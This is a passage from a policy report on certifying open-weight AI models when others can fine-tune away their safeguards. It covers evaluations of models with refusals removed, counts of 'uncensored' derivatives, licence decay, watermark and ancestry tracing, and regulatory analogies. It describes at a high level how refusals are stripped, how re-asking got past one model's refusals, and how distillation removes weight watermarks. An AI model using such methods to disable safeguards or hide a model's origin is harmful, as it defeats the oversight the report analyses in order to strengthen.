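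By this description, the company trained the models to comply but did not train them to be better at biology or hacking, which OpenAI had done. The result therefore supports a narrower claim about what happens when someone removes the refusals. The post also gives conclusions without scores. Willison (2026) remarked in *Inkling* that the accompanying model card, the developer's description of its model, was much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

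Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make an existing danger easier to exploit, which test scores can fail to show.

Government testers have examined other open-weight models, but less aggressively. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking tasks. The safeguards were hardly an obstacle, since asking again was enough to get past V4-Pro's occasional refusals. AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability and says its results are probably slightly too low. AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3, which, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, helped develop exploits without objecting. Tests like these are most useful to a certifier for estimating B, the ability already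 available.

### From test results to a release decision

The November 2026 framework mentioned above makes the worst case a condition of release. Its publishers are Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models. They sort models into three zones:

- Green: the developer may release the weights in full, but only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for modified versions too, including maliciously fine-tuned ones.
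- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so access should be restricted or widen in stages.
- Red: the developer suspends the release.

To assign a model to a zone, an assessor weighs what its weights make possible, where people will run it, who might misuse it and how well society could withstand the harm. An open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody controls access to it. The assessor also has to consider users with more skill than average, because a professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for everyone else. The framework has no formula for combining the four factors, so two careful assessors could put the same model in different zones.

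The framework also calls for developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change to the training data, the later training, the architecture, the model's use of tools or the form of release. It cites Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (June 2026) in support of designing evaluations specifically for open weights instead of reusing those for closed models. The duty to retest would prevent a developer from using an old certificate for its next version. It would not apply to strangers who modify a published model, so the original test has to allow for what they might do.

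Staged release gives testers more time while the developer can still change its mind. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing the weights because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then widened access and offered the model through its own service, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying weights before.

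The framework presents this release as an example to follow, but Z.ai helped write the framework, and the account of the release includes no results for fine-tuned versions. The case is evidence that a developer will postpone an irreversible step, but it doesn't establish how dangerous a modified GLM-5.3 could be.

Thinking Machines proposes a further stage in which customers fine-tune the model on the company's servers, as they already can with some closed models. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this stage as a rehearsal for release would normally not restrict the training data, so that it could observe realistic misuse. But the rehearsal can miss malicious users, because someone who expects the weights in two weeks can wait for them to avoid being watched.

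### How the claim can turn out to be wrong

Later attackers may train the model better than the testers did, which would make the measured C too low. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training data were limited and their tools simple. An attacker could also add back the weapons-related text that OpenAI had filtered out. However, the testers used OpenAI's most effective training methods on a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. They also found that o4-mini, a closed model trained without the same reduction in biology data, did about as well on biology, so restoring the data might gain an attacker little. These points are a good answer for attackers of 2025, but attackers have no deadline and can use methods invented later. A certificate should therefore state the testers' budget, data and methods, as a resistance rating would.

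Ability can also rise without any change to the weights. Most of the improvement in the biology version of gpt-oss came from removing refusals and from browsing, so a better search tool might raise its score again. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a little fine-tuning and repeated reasoning can raise models' abilities well beyond those advertised. A new tool will often work with rival models too, in which case B rises along with C and the marginal claim may still hold. The public is still in more danger, but a certificate that reports only the difference between B and C would not show this.

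The baseline rises as open-weight models improve, even if nobody invents a new tool. AISI found that the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. A higher baseline makes an old certificate easier to defend, since a model that added little risk in 2025 adds even less compared with its successors. It also makes it easier for the next, more dangerous model to pass.

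The choice of baseline matters as much as its date. A company can monitor the use of a closed model and can withdraw it, which would lower B while the open-weight model stayed in circulation. A cautious certifier would therefore compare a model mainly with what people can already run unsupervised. The comparison should also include price, because an attacker may do far more of something they can already do if it becomes much cheaper. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with the closed model Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much.

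Small increases can add up even if every certificate is true. If each new model is allowed to score up to 3 points more than the best one already available, ten releases in a row could raise the available ability by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this, and the framework recommends regular reviews of the cumulative trend. It would be more dependable to add a fixed limit, A, and require C ≤ A as well as C ≤ B + m. OpenAI's comparison with o3 worked somewhat like this, because o3 was below a threshold that did not depend on what competitors had released.

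### Why the certificate should expire

A worst-case certificate needs an expiry date because whether it remains true depends on attack methods, tools and rival models, which change even if the weights stay the same. When it expires, an assessor has to check again whether C is still below the limits.

The weights cannot be recalled when a certificate expires, but a hosting site might stop offering the model, and a company might choose a different one for its next product. Under the framework, if a model moves into the red zone after release, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. For hacking, AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. With a lag of a few months, the three-year term of a management-system certificate would be far too long. A review every few months, and another whenever someone publishes a much stronger attack, would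 fit the evidence better.

A model that fails a later review has already been released, so the certifier has to exercise most of its caution in the first decision. It should leave enough room below the limit for likely improvements in attacks and tools.

This test becomes harder to pass as models improve. Much of the case for releasing gpt-oss was that it was still poor at some dangerous tasks. It fell short of experts at debugging protocols and made no progress on the simulated networks without hints. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models now outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, and that open models generally lag by four to eight months. Once an open-weight model has such abilities, a test without safeguards will reveal them, and the developer cannot dismiss the result by pointing out that the released version refuses dangerous requests.

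The developer could then try to keep the dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or argue that society's defences have improved. It could also point to an equally capable open-weight model that is already available, unless it is the first developer to reach that level of capability. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for stricter release conditions as capability rises, and suggests that some future weights might be available only to verified users.

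## What is known about modified models in circulation

People have already published thousands of open-weight models with their safeguards removed. These are the kind of modified versions that pre-release testers try to anticipate. Researchers have counted them, mostly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but nobody has a good measure of how much people use them.

### Counts of models without safeguards

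The most recent count is 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The team searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and reviewed everything 15 prolific accounts had published. A language model then sorted the 17,727 candidates. It classified 3,471 as original models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, 8,164 as compressed copies of such models that can run on ordinary computers, 547 as merged models, and 178 as malicious datasets.

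These figures count published entries, so the same weights can appear several times. The team did not check the sorting against human judgements, so the error rate is unknown. The total of about 12,000 is small compared with the 2.1 million public models on Hugging Face in October 2025.

People published about 89 original modified models a month until November 2025, when a new program reduced the work to a single command. The average since then has been about 338 a month. Copying is much more concentrated than the production of originals, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the compressed copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its 936 compressed copies still exist elsewhere.

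About 57 percent of the entries came from Western base models and 38 percent from Chinese ones. Meta's Llama accounted for roughly half of the Western entries with an identifiable base, and Alibaba's Qwen for 80 percent of the Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new entries rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent. The team attributes the rise to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models.

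Models with 3 to 8 billion weights made up 41 percent of the entries. The safety gap measurements showed that small models have less dangerous knowledge than large ones, so removing their refusals exposes less of it. The number of altered models is therefore a poor guide to how much dangerous ability is in circulation.

An earlier study, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), counted 8,608 modified models. Another, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), counted 11,598 without relying on models' names. Lin, Li and colleagues built a network of 17,104 models and the datasets connected with them, linking each model to those it was made from. They labelled a small share by hand and trained a program to infer the remaining labels from the links. For example, a model trained on a dataset of harmful answers probably lacks safeguards even if its description does not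 mention it. The team tested 84 randomly chosen models from those they had identified, and all 84 lacked safeguards. An error rate above 4 percent among the identified models is therefore unlikely, but the test does not show how many modified models they missed.

Lin and colleagues also reported that twenty-five of the models had more than a million downloads each, and one had over 19 million. But their definition includes models that never had safeguards, and that last one is an ordinary base model from Mistral, so its popularity is not evidence of demand for models with their refusals removed. A third of the models had also spread to five other hosting platforms.

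Models labeled "uncensored" may not comply with every request. According to 10a Labs, an early version of Sokhansanj's study found that such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests.

10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended one of these models, and classified 411 of them, or 25 percent, as malicious by design. The others could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began before the one-command program appeared, at about the time that compressed models became easier to install. This suggests that ease of installation matters more than the number of models available, though the only evidence is that the two changes happened at about the same time.

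### How far use restrictions travel

A certificate is useful to the next user only if its conditions are passed on with the model. Licence terms are the closest existing test of whether that would happen. Some developers forbid uses such as surveillance or writing malware, but when someone modifies the model and uploads the result, the terms appear with the new version only if that person restates them.

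In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and extracted 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it. They used a program to classify each licence by whether it restricted harmful uses. In a test on 200 licence texts with agreed answers, 96 percent of the texts the program flagged as restrictive did contain such restrictions, and it flagged 91 percent of the texts that contained them. The team then followed the 133,812 descendants of 1,916 original models with restrictions through up to ten steps of modification.

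The share of descendants that still displayed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps. As a formula, the share left after h steps is roughly

2^(−h/1.31)

which gives 59 percent after one step, 35 percent after two and 20 percent after three.

The team also measured how often public records were good enough to determine which licence terms applied to a model. A model failed if it had no recognisable licence, if one of its ancestors had none, or if it merged models with conflicting terms and the records did not resolve the conflict. Only 38 percent of direct derivatives, which are one step from the original model, passed. The share rose above half at some points between the second and fourth steps, then fell to 26 percent at the sixth and 9 percent at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the seventh step the "governance horizon" because it is the first at which the share is below 20 percent.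 The term makes the earlier steps sound safer than they are, since most direct derivatives had already failed.

Python packages kept their licence restrictions better than models did. Xu and colleagues scored how restrictive licences were among packages that depended on a strictly licensed one. The average fell from 1 to 0.42 in two steps of dependency, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Packages list their dependencies in machine-readable form, whereas whoever uploads a model decides what its description says. The comparison with models is rough because the two measures differ.

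In a simulation, making derivatives inherit their parents' licences did not change the horizon when the rule reached fewer than half of the unlabelled models. Many of those models have no ancestor with clear terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence began to help when the rule reached a quarter of them.

Many developers set no use restrictions on their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 61.4 percent of the top 500 models carry permissive licences. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced licences from datasets through models to applications and found that permissive terms lasted the whole way 95.1 percent of the time, compared with less than 7 percent for every category of licence that imposed obligations. *AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) found a licensing risk or conflict in 55.46 percent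 of 908,449 related models, including derivatives of Llama 3 relabelled with a permissive licence.

People evidently keep the licence terms that impose no obligations on them. A safety certificate would combine a mark that attracts users with conditions that limit what the mark covers. If uploaders treated certificates as they treat licences, they would copy the mark and drop the conditions.

### Business users

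The most detailed recent account of business use is a political document, a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairs of two US House committees published it in November 2026. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later paid to remove. The other committee's press release is titled *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The chairs want government support for American alternatives and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. They did not examine the use of American open-weight models, and the three companies they focus on are not a representative sample.

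The three companies are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* that they used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. According to the chairs, the models' attractions are low cost, easy customisation and good performance.

Airbnb told investigators that it runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash reported that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it spent at least $5,000 each in computing and operating costs.

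Airbnb's versions are derivatives, so an artifact certificate for Alibaba's original file would not cover them. Airbnb could have them tested, since it knows what it changed, but a company that buys software may not know which model is inside. The chairs warn that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products". They recommend an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product, which would help buyers trace a model from any country.

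Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. Without payments or contracts, a developer has no customer list and could not notify the companies that rely on its model if a certifier withdrew the certificate.

### Telling whether a copy is the certified one

A matching hash or valid signature identifies only an exact copy. Even harmless compression changes the hash, and Sokhansanj found that more than half of the modified models were in a format meant for consumer hardware. A certifier could also test the common compressed versions and list their hashes.

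Watermarks can sometimes identify a model after somebody has altered it. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds. The first is added to text as the model generates it, but whoever runs the model can switch that procedure off. The second is an unusual response that the model is trained to give to a secret input, and the third is a pattern hidden in the weights.

Suppose a developer marks a model with a hidden pattern by adding 0.0001 to a secretly chosen half of its billion weights and subtracting 0.0001 from the other half. To check a file for the pattern, the developer reverses the sign of every weight in the second half and averages all billion. If a typical weight is about 0.02 in size, the average will usually be within 0.000001 of zero for an unmarked model and about 0.0001 for the marked one, at least a hundred times larger. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights in ways unrelated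 to the pattern, so its effects on the average mostly cancel out.

Someone who wants to remove the mark can train a new model to imitate the old one's answers, a process called distillation. The new weights will not contain the mark. Rearranging the model's internal units can also hide it, because this moves the numbers without changing the calculation. Casper and colleagues report that some marks in weights resist removal fairly well but remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of changes. Marks in generated text can become undetectable after compression, fine-tuning or merging. People can also forge marks in AI-generated content, according to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, so a mark does not prove origin either.

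Researchers can infer a model's ancestry from its weights without embedding an identifying mark in them. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative's weights stay close to its parent's, while two models trained separately from different random starting points have unrelated weights. Researchers have used these similarities to test whether two models are related and to reconstruct family trees of models.

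Comparing two models takes little compute, but mapping how all the models on a platform are related takes millions of comparisons. A certifier needs fewer, because it only has to compare each suspect file with the certified models. The methods still don't work well on merged models, and distillation can produce a descendant with a different design. Casper and colleagues also note that better methods are needed against people who deliberately hide a model's origin.

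Ancestry inference can identify a renamed derivative and show which certificate someone might wrongly attach to it. But even a correct result doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests, because a model that has lost its refusals after five training steps is still obviously related to the original. The user has to test the model to find that out.

Developers say little about any of these methods. Casper and colleagues examined the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, and none mentioned provenance techniques, which trace where a model came from. Some developers may use them without reporting it.

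### Monitoring systems after release

Organisations that run a model can observe more than outsiders can, but they have few agreed ways to monitor it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-4) draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It lists the problems the participants raised but does not measure how common each one is.

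Participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools. They were often unsure what to measure, or what to do after finding something abnormal. Incident databases use different criteria, and one participant did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

A developer also may not learn how its model is being used unless the company running it monitors that use and reports back. Privacy law and promises to business customers can prevent that company from sharing its logs. These difficulties arise even when a known organisation runs the system and wants to cooperate. Rao and colleagues studied only the monitoring of a system and the components it interacts with, not the spread of models.

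### What outsiders cannot observe

Researchers can count derivatives only if someone has published them, so they miss any model that a person fine-tunes at home and keeps private. The places 10a Labs say they did not search include private collections, direct downloads and several other platforms. Scanning the internet finds a little more. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) examined 320,102 publicly reachable services that run language models, but such a scan would miss a model on a disconnected laptop.

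Download counts are a poor measure of how much a model is used. They can overstate use, because an automated system may fetch the same file many times and a person may download a model and never open it. They can also understate it, because a single download can supply a service with thousands of users. Nobody can correct for these errors without records from the people who run the models.

There is even less evidence of actual harm. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* calls the evidence on how people use altered models anecdotal. In one case, a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The 411 malicious software projects show what their makers intended, but not whether anyone used them successfully.

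Investigators sometimes identify the family of models behind an attack. After hackers breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026, the attacker was found to have used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Many derivatives can fit that description. Investigators would normally need the model file itself, or reliable records from the computer that ran it, to establish which derivative an attacker used and whether anyone had certified its parent.

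## How law and other industries treat a certified product after modification

Even when investigators can identify a modified model, someone must decide whether the parent model's certificate applies to it and who is responsible for the change. Other industries settled these questions for their own products long ago. Some require a new test or require the modifier to get approval. Others approve certain changes in advance, or certify only how long a product withstands attack.

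### Cryptographic modules: test the changed product again

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. The vendor is responsible for getting its module validated. According to NIST's *Process from Vendor to Validation*, the vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the laboratory submits its results to NIST and its Canadian partner agency for validation.

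How much retesting a change needs depends on its size. Under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, a module counts as new if more than 30 percent of its security-relevant content has changed, according to *Zen or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance*, a guide by the testing laboratory atsec. Smaller changes get a shorter retest and a new five-year certificate. Patches for publicly listed vulnerabilities have a faster route, in which NIST waives its fee, the laboratory repeats the relevant tests, and the existing certificate keeps its expiry date. Without that route, a vendor might put off fixing a flaw to avoid losing its certificate.

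The rules are enforceable because a vendor that skips the retest loses sales to the US government, a large customer, and to its contractors. *FIPS 140-3*, a guide by the security company Keyfactor, explains that federal agencies and their contractors may buy only validated modules to protect federal data.

An assessor of AI models could copy the graduated retests and the fast route for repairs, but not the 30 percent rule. Engineers can read a module's code to see which security functions a change affects, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a few training steps that barely change the weights can remove the model's refusals. People who weaken their own encryption mostly endanger their own data, so they have a reason to want the validated version, whereas people who remove a model's refusals mostly endanger others. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lists vendors,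 laboratories, validation authorities and users as the programme's participants, with no separate role for an outsider who changes the module and passes it on.

### Aircraft: make the modifier obtain a certificate

An aircraft design needs a type certificate before anyone can use it commercially. A company that wants to make a major change to someone else's certified design must obtain a supplemental type certificate. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives the example of a company that develops winglets, upturned wing tips that save fuel, for an existing aircraft. The company must show that the winglets are sound and that the whole aircraft is still safe with them attached. Minor changes get lighter treatment, while a fundamental redesign of the flight control software may require a new type certificate.

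Applied to AI, this rule would require anyone who modifies a model with a LoRA adapter to test the two together. This is the right test because the adapter does nothing alone, and examining the original model alone does not show how the combination will behave.

Aviation authorities can enforce the rule because every aircraft has a registration and needs a certificate of airworthiness to fly. Inspectors can check an aircraft's maintenance records and ground it. A modified model needs no registration and can run on a home computer. Far more people also modify models than aircraft. 10a Labs found that people publish hundreds of models a month with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face alone. Even a conscientious modifier may struggle to do the equivalent of an airworthiness analysis, because downstream developers often know little about how the original model was built, as Williams and colleagues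 point out.

### Medical devices: approve planned changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the manufacturer of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in December 2022, and two years later the FDA published final guidance for devices that use AI. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the effect on the device's benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

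Suppose a program that looks for tumours in chest scans has a plan for retraining on images from new scanners. The plan might require the retrained version to find at least as many tumours as the old one in a fixed set of test images, without more false alarms. Only a version that passes can go to hospitals. Adding a new disease would need a separate application because the plan covers only tumours.

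The manufacturer of a medical device is responsible for obtaining any required authorisation, and the FDA can enforce this because selling a device without it is illegal. Under US rules, a different company that significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use is a "remanufacturer" and has its own duties.

A certified region of weights would be a mathematical version of such a plan, and an AI developer could also write an ordinary plan for its own updates. But the FDA's plan works because the manufacturer decides which version reaches hospitals. Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone who downloads them can ignore its list of approved changes.

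### Safes: certify resistance for a stated time

The certification company UL tests burglary-resistant safes on the assumption that somebody will attack them. Under its standard, UL 687, technicians study a safe's design and then try to break in. A TL-15 safe must resist common hand tools, drills and portable power tools for 15 minutes, and a TL-30 safe must resist a wider set, including power saws and abrasive cutting wheels, for 30 minutes. Ratings that begin with TRTL add cutting torches. Only time spent using the tools counts, not pauses to rest or change a drill bit.

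A manufacturer submits a safe to UL for testing and has to keep building it to the tested design. UL enforces its rating by controlling the use of its mark and inspecting factories. No general law requires a shop to own a rated safe, but insurers give shops a commercial reason to own one by tying the cover they offer to the rating.

A safe's burglary rating is the closest model for a tamper-resistance rating, because the certificate remains accurate after someone breaks the product. The comparison fails in two ways. A safe that resists attack for thirty minutes is useful to a jeweller because an alarm may bring the police in ten, but nobody will interrupt a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model, and the attack can run for weeks. The first person to remove a model's safeguards can also publish an adapter that works on every copy, whereas a burglar who breaks into a safe has opened only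 that one. A rating for weights therefore has to be read as the resources needed for the first successful attack.

### The European Union's one-third test

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, roughly the organisation that develops the model and markets it under its own name. Under the act, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the act does not specify when the person who did it becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another organisation's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale danger specific to the most capable models. The act presumes that a model has such high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵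 operations.

As an indicative criterion, the European Commission uses computing power: the modification should have taken more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per weight to process a token and four more to work out the corrections.

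Take a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Now suppose someone fine-tunes the model on 500,000 tokens, enough for a thousand harmful questions and answers of 500 tokens each:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁵) = 2.1 × 10¹⁷ operations

This is ten million times below the threshold. P is the same in both calculations, so the test is whether the modifier trained on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, in this case 5 trillion. Even the longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models were about 600 times too small to reach the threshold. Refusal ablation edits the weights directly and involves no training.

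Modifiers who do not know the original model's training computation, and cannot estimate it, use a fixed threshold instead. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the thresholds work out as follows:

| What the modifier knows | Threshold in operations | Training tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Original training took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion |
| Original computation unknown, model without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | 79 billion |
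| Original computation unknown, model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 trillion |

For the model in the example, the threshold is 63 times lower if the modifier cannot find out the original figure. The fine-tuning on 500,000 tokens is still about 160,000 times below that lower threshold.

The Commission set the threshold this high because it expects a modification of that size to change a model substantially and, in the case of systemic risk, in ways the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen. It acknowledges that few modifications may reach the threshold today and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. A relative threshold also avoids penalising people who modify small models.

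The amount of computation used to modify a model is a weak guide even to how much its capabilities change. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Davidson and others of ways to improve a finished model, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

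A modifier who becomes a provider has fairly light duties if the original model carries no systemic risk. They must document the modification and the data used for it, and have a copyright policy for that data. If the original carries systemic risk, the modified version is presumed to have high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify the Commission, and evaluate and reduce the risks as the original provider had to.

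### Whether the qualitative test could catch cheap fine-tuning

The one-third figure is only indicative, so a regulator could in principle treat a modification below it as significant. Two law firms' guides, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) and CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, give significant change as the condition for becoming a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the EU's AI Office also suggested earlier that modifying a model with systemic risk should create new duties when it significantly changes that risk.

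The European Commission's answers to common questions are narrower. Under them, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original computation. Neither document is legally binding. The Commission promises to consider each case individually, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively.

Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model would probably not meet the qualitative test either. The model's training took less than 10²⁵ operations, so it is not presumed to pose systemic risk, and unless it qualified as a systemic-risk model in some other way, there would be no systemic risk to change. To show a change in generality or capabilities, a regulator would have to argue that answering harmful requests is a new capability, because fine-tuning that removes refusals leaves scores on ordinary tests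 almost unchanged. It is more natural to say that the model already had the capability and now answers such requests.

The argument is stronger for a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must reduce systemic risk, refusal training is one way to do so, and removing the refusals restores the risk. However, the Commission ignores the provider's safeguards when it decides whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, because a capable model poses the risk with or without them. A modifier could argue that if adding safeguards does not take a model out of the class, removing them cannot significantly change its systemic risk. That argument confuses whether a risk exists with how large it is, and a court might well reject it. But the Commission's explanation for the threshold also favours the modifier, since the original provider can easily foresee that people will remove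 refusals.

This suggests that the original provider remains mostly responsible for cheap modifications. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life, with no exemption for open-source models. A provider that tests only the version with its refusals intact has not tested the most predictable modification, which is removing those refusals.

When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a company's service, the Commission treats control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding which of them made the modification. Any change the original provider makes to its own model counts as part of that model's lifecycle. The law can therefore treat two files with different hashes as one model, so a certificate tied to a hash would expire more often than the provider's legal duties change.

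Someone who uploads a stripped model as a hobby may fall outside the rules altogether. The act defines making a model available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", though the supply can be free. A company that sold access to a stripped version of a very capable model would be a much better target for enforcement.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such a company's models, restrict access to them and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models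 under AI Act*, the office prefers technical discussions and keeps its formal powers for cases where those fail. This approach works only if the company can be found and wants to stay in the European market. The Commission can also order a provider to recall a model, but if the weights have been published, a recall would stop the provider from distributing them further without removing existing copies.

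### California and New York

California nearly made original developers explicitly responsible for cheap modifications of their models. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million would have become the developer of a new covered model. Modifications below either threshold would have produced "covered model derivatives", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to implement safeguards against critical harms from those as well. Critical harms included mass casualties from biological weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks.

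The bill made some allowance for open weights by requiring developers to be able to fully shut down only the copies and derivatives they controlled. This did not satisfy opponents such as the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued in Fortune in August 2024 that developers cannot predict every use of their models and that the bill would discourage open release. Her objection is strong for unexpected uses but weaker for the removal of refusals, which a developer can predict and test for before release. "Reasonable care" under the bill might have come to mean such testing.

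Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He did not base the veto on the bill's treatment of derivatives.

A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It again covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it counts later fine-tuning towards the total. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to report, so each company largely sets its own threshold.

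SB 53 does not make the original developer responsible for what other people do with published weights, but its effect on those people is less clear. Someone who lightly fine-tunes a frontier model has arguably trained a model whose total computation exceeds the law's compute threshold, though it would be odd to count five training steps as training a frontier model. Either way, the heaviest duties apply only above the revenue threshold, which excludes almost everyone who publishes models with their safeguards removed.

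New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered one kind of derived model, a model made by distilling a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million. It had no similar rule for cheap fine-tuning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, so it too is aimed mainly at large developers and their own models.

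### Liability when a modified product causes harm

Under product liability law, modification becomes an issue after someone has been hurt. The EU's Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

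Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part their modification did not affect. That may be simple for a machine with a new motor, but it could be very difficult for a fine-tuned model, because training can change behaviour unrelated to the subject of the training data. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, for example, training on harmless instruction data weakened refusals.

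If no product safety rule sets a threshold, a modification is substantial when it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, alters an existing one or increases the risk. Removing a model's refusals clearly increases the risk, but a careful developer will have foreseen it and may even have tested a version without them before release. Under a literal reading, the person who removed the refusals could then avoid being treated as a manufacturer because the original developer was thorough. A court might avoid that result by distinguishing between a change the developer planned for and one it only warned about.

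The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover many hobbyists. Individuals can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but companies cannot claim for their own losses. The directive is most likely to matter to businesses that build products on fine-tuned models. They would have a financial reason to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, even though the AI Act's one-third test does not make them providers.

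### Options for regulating downstream developers

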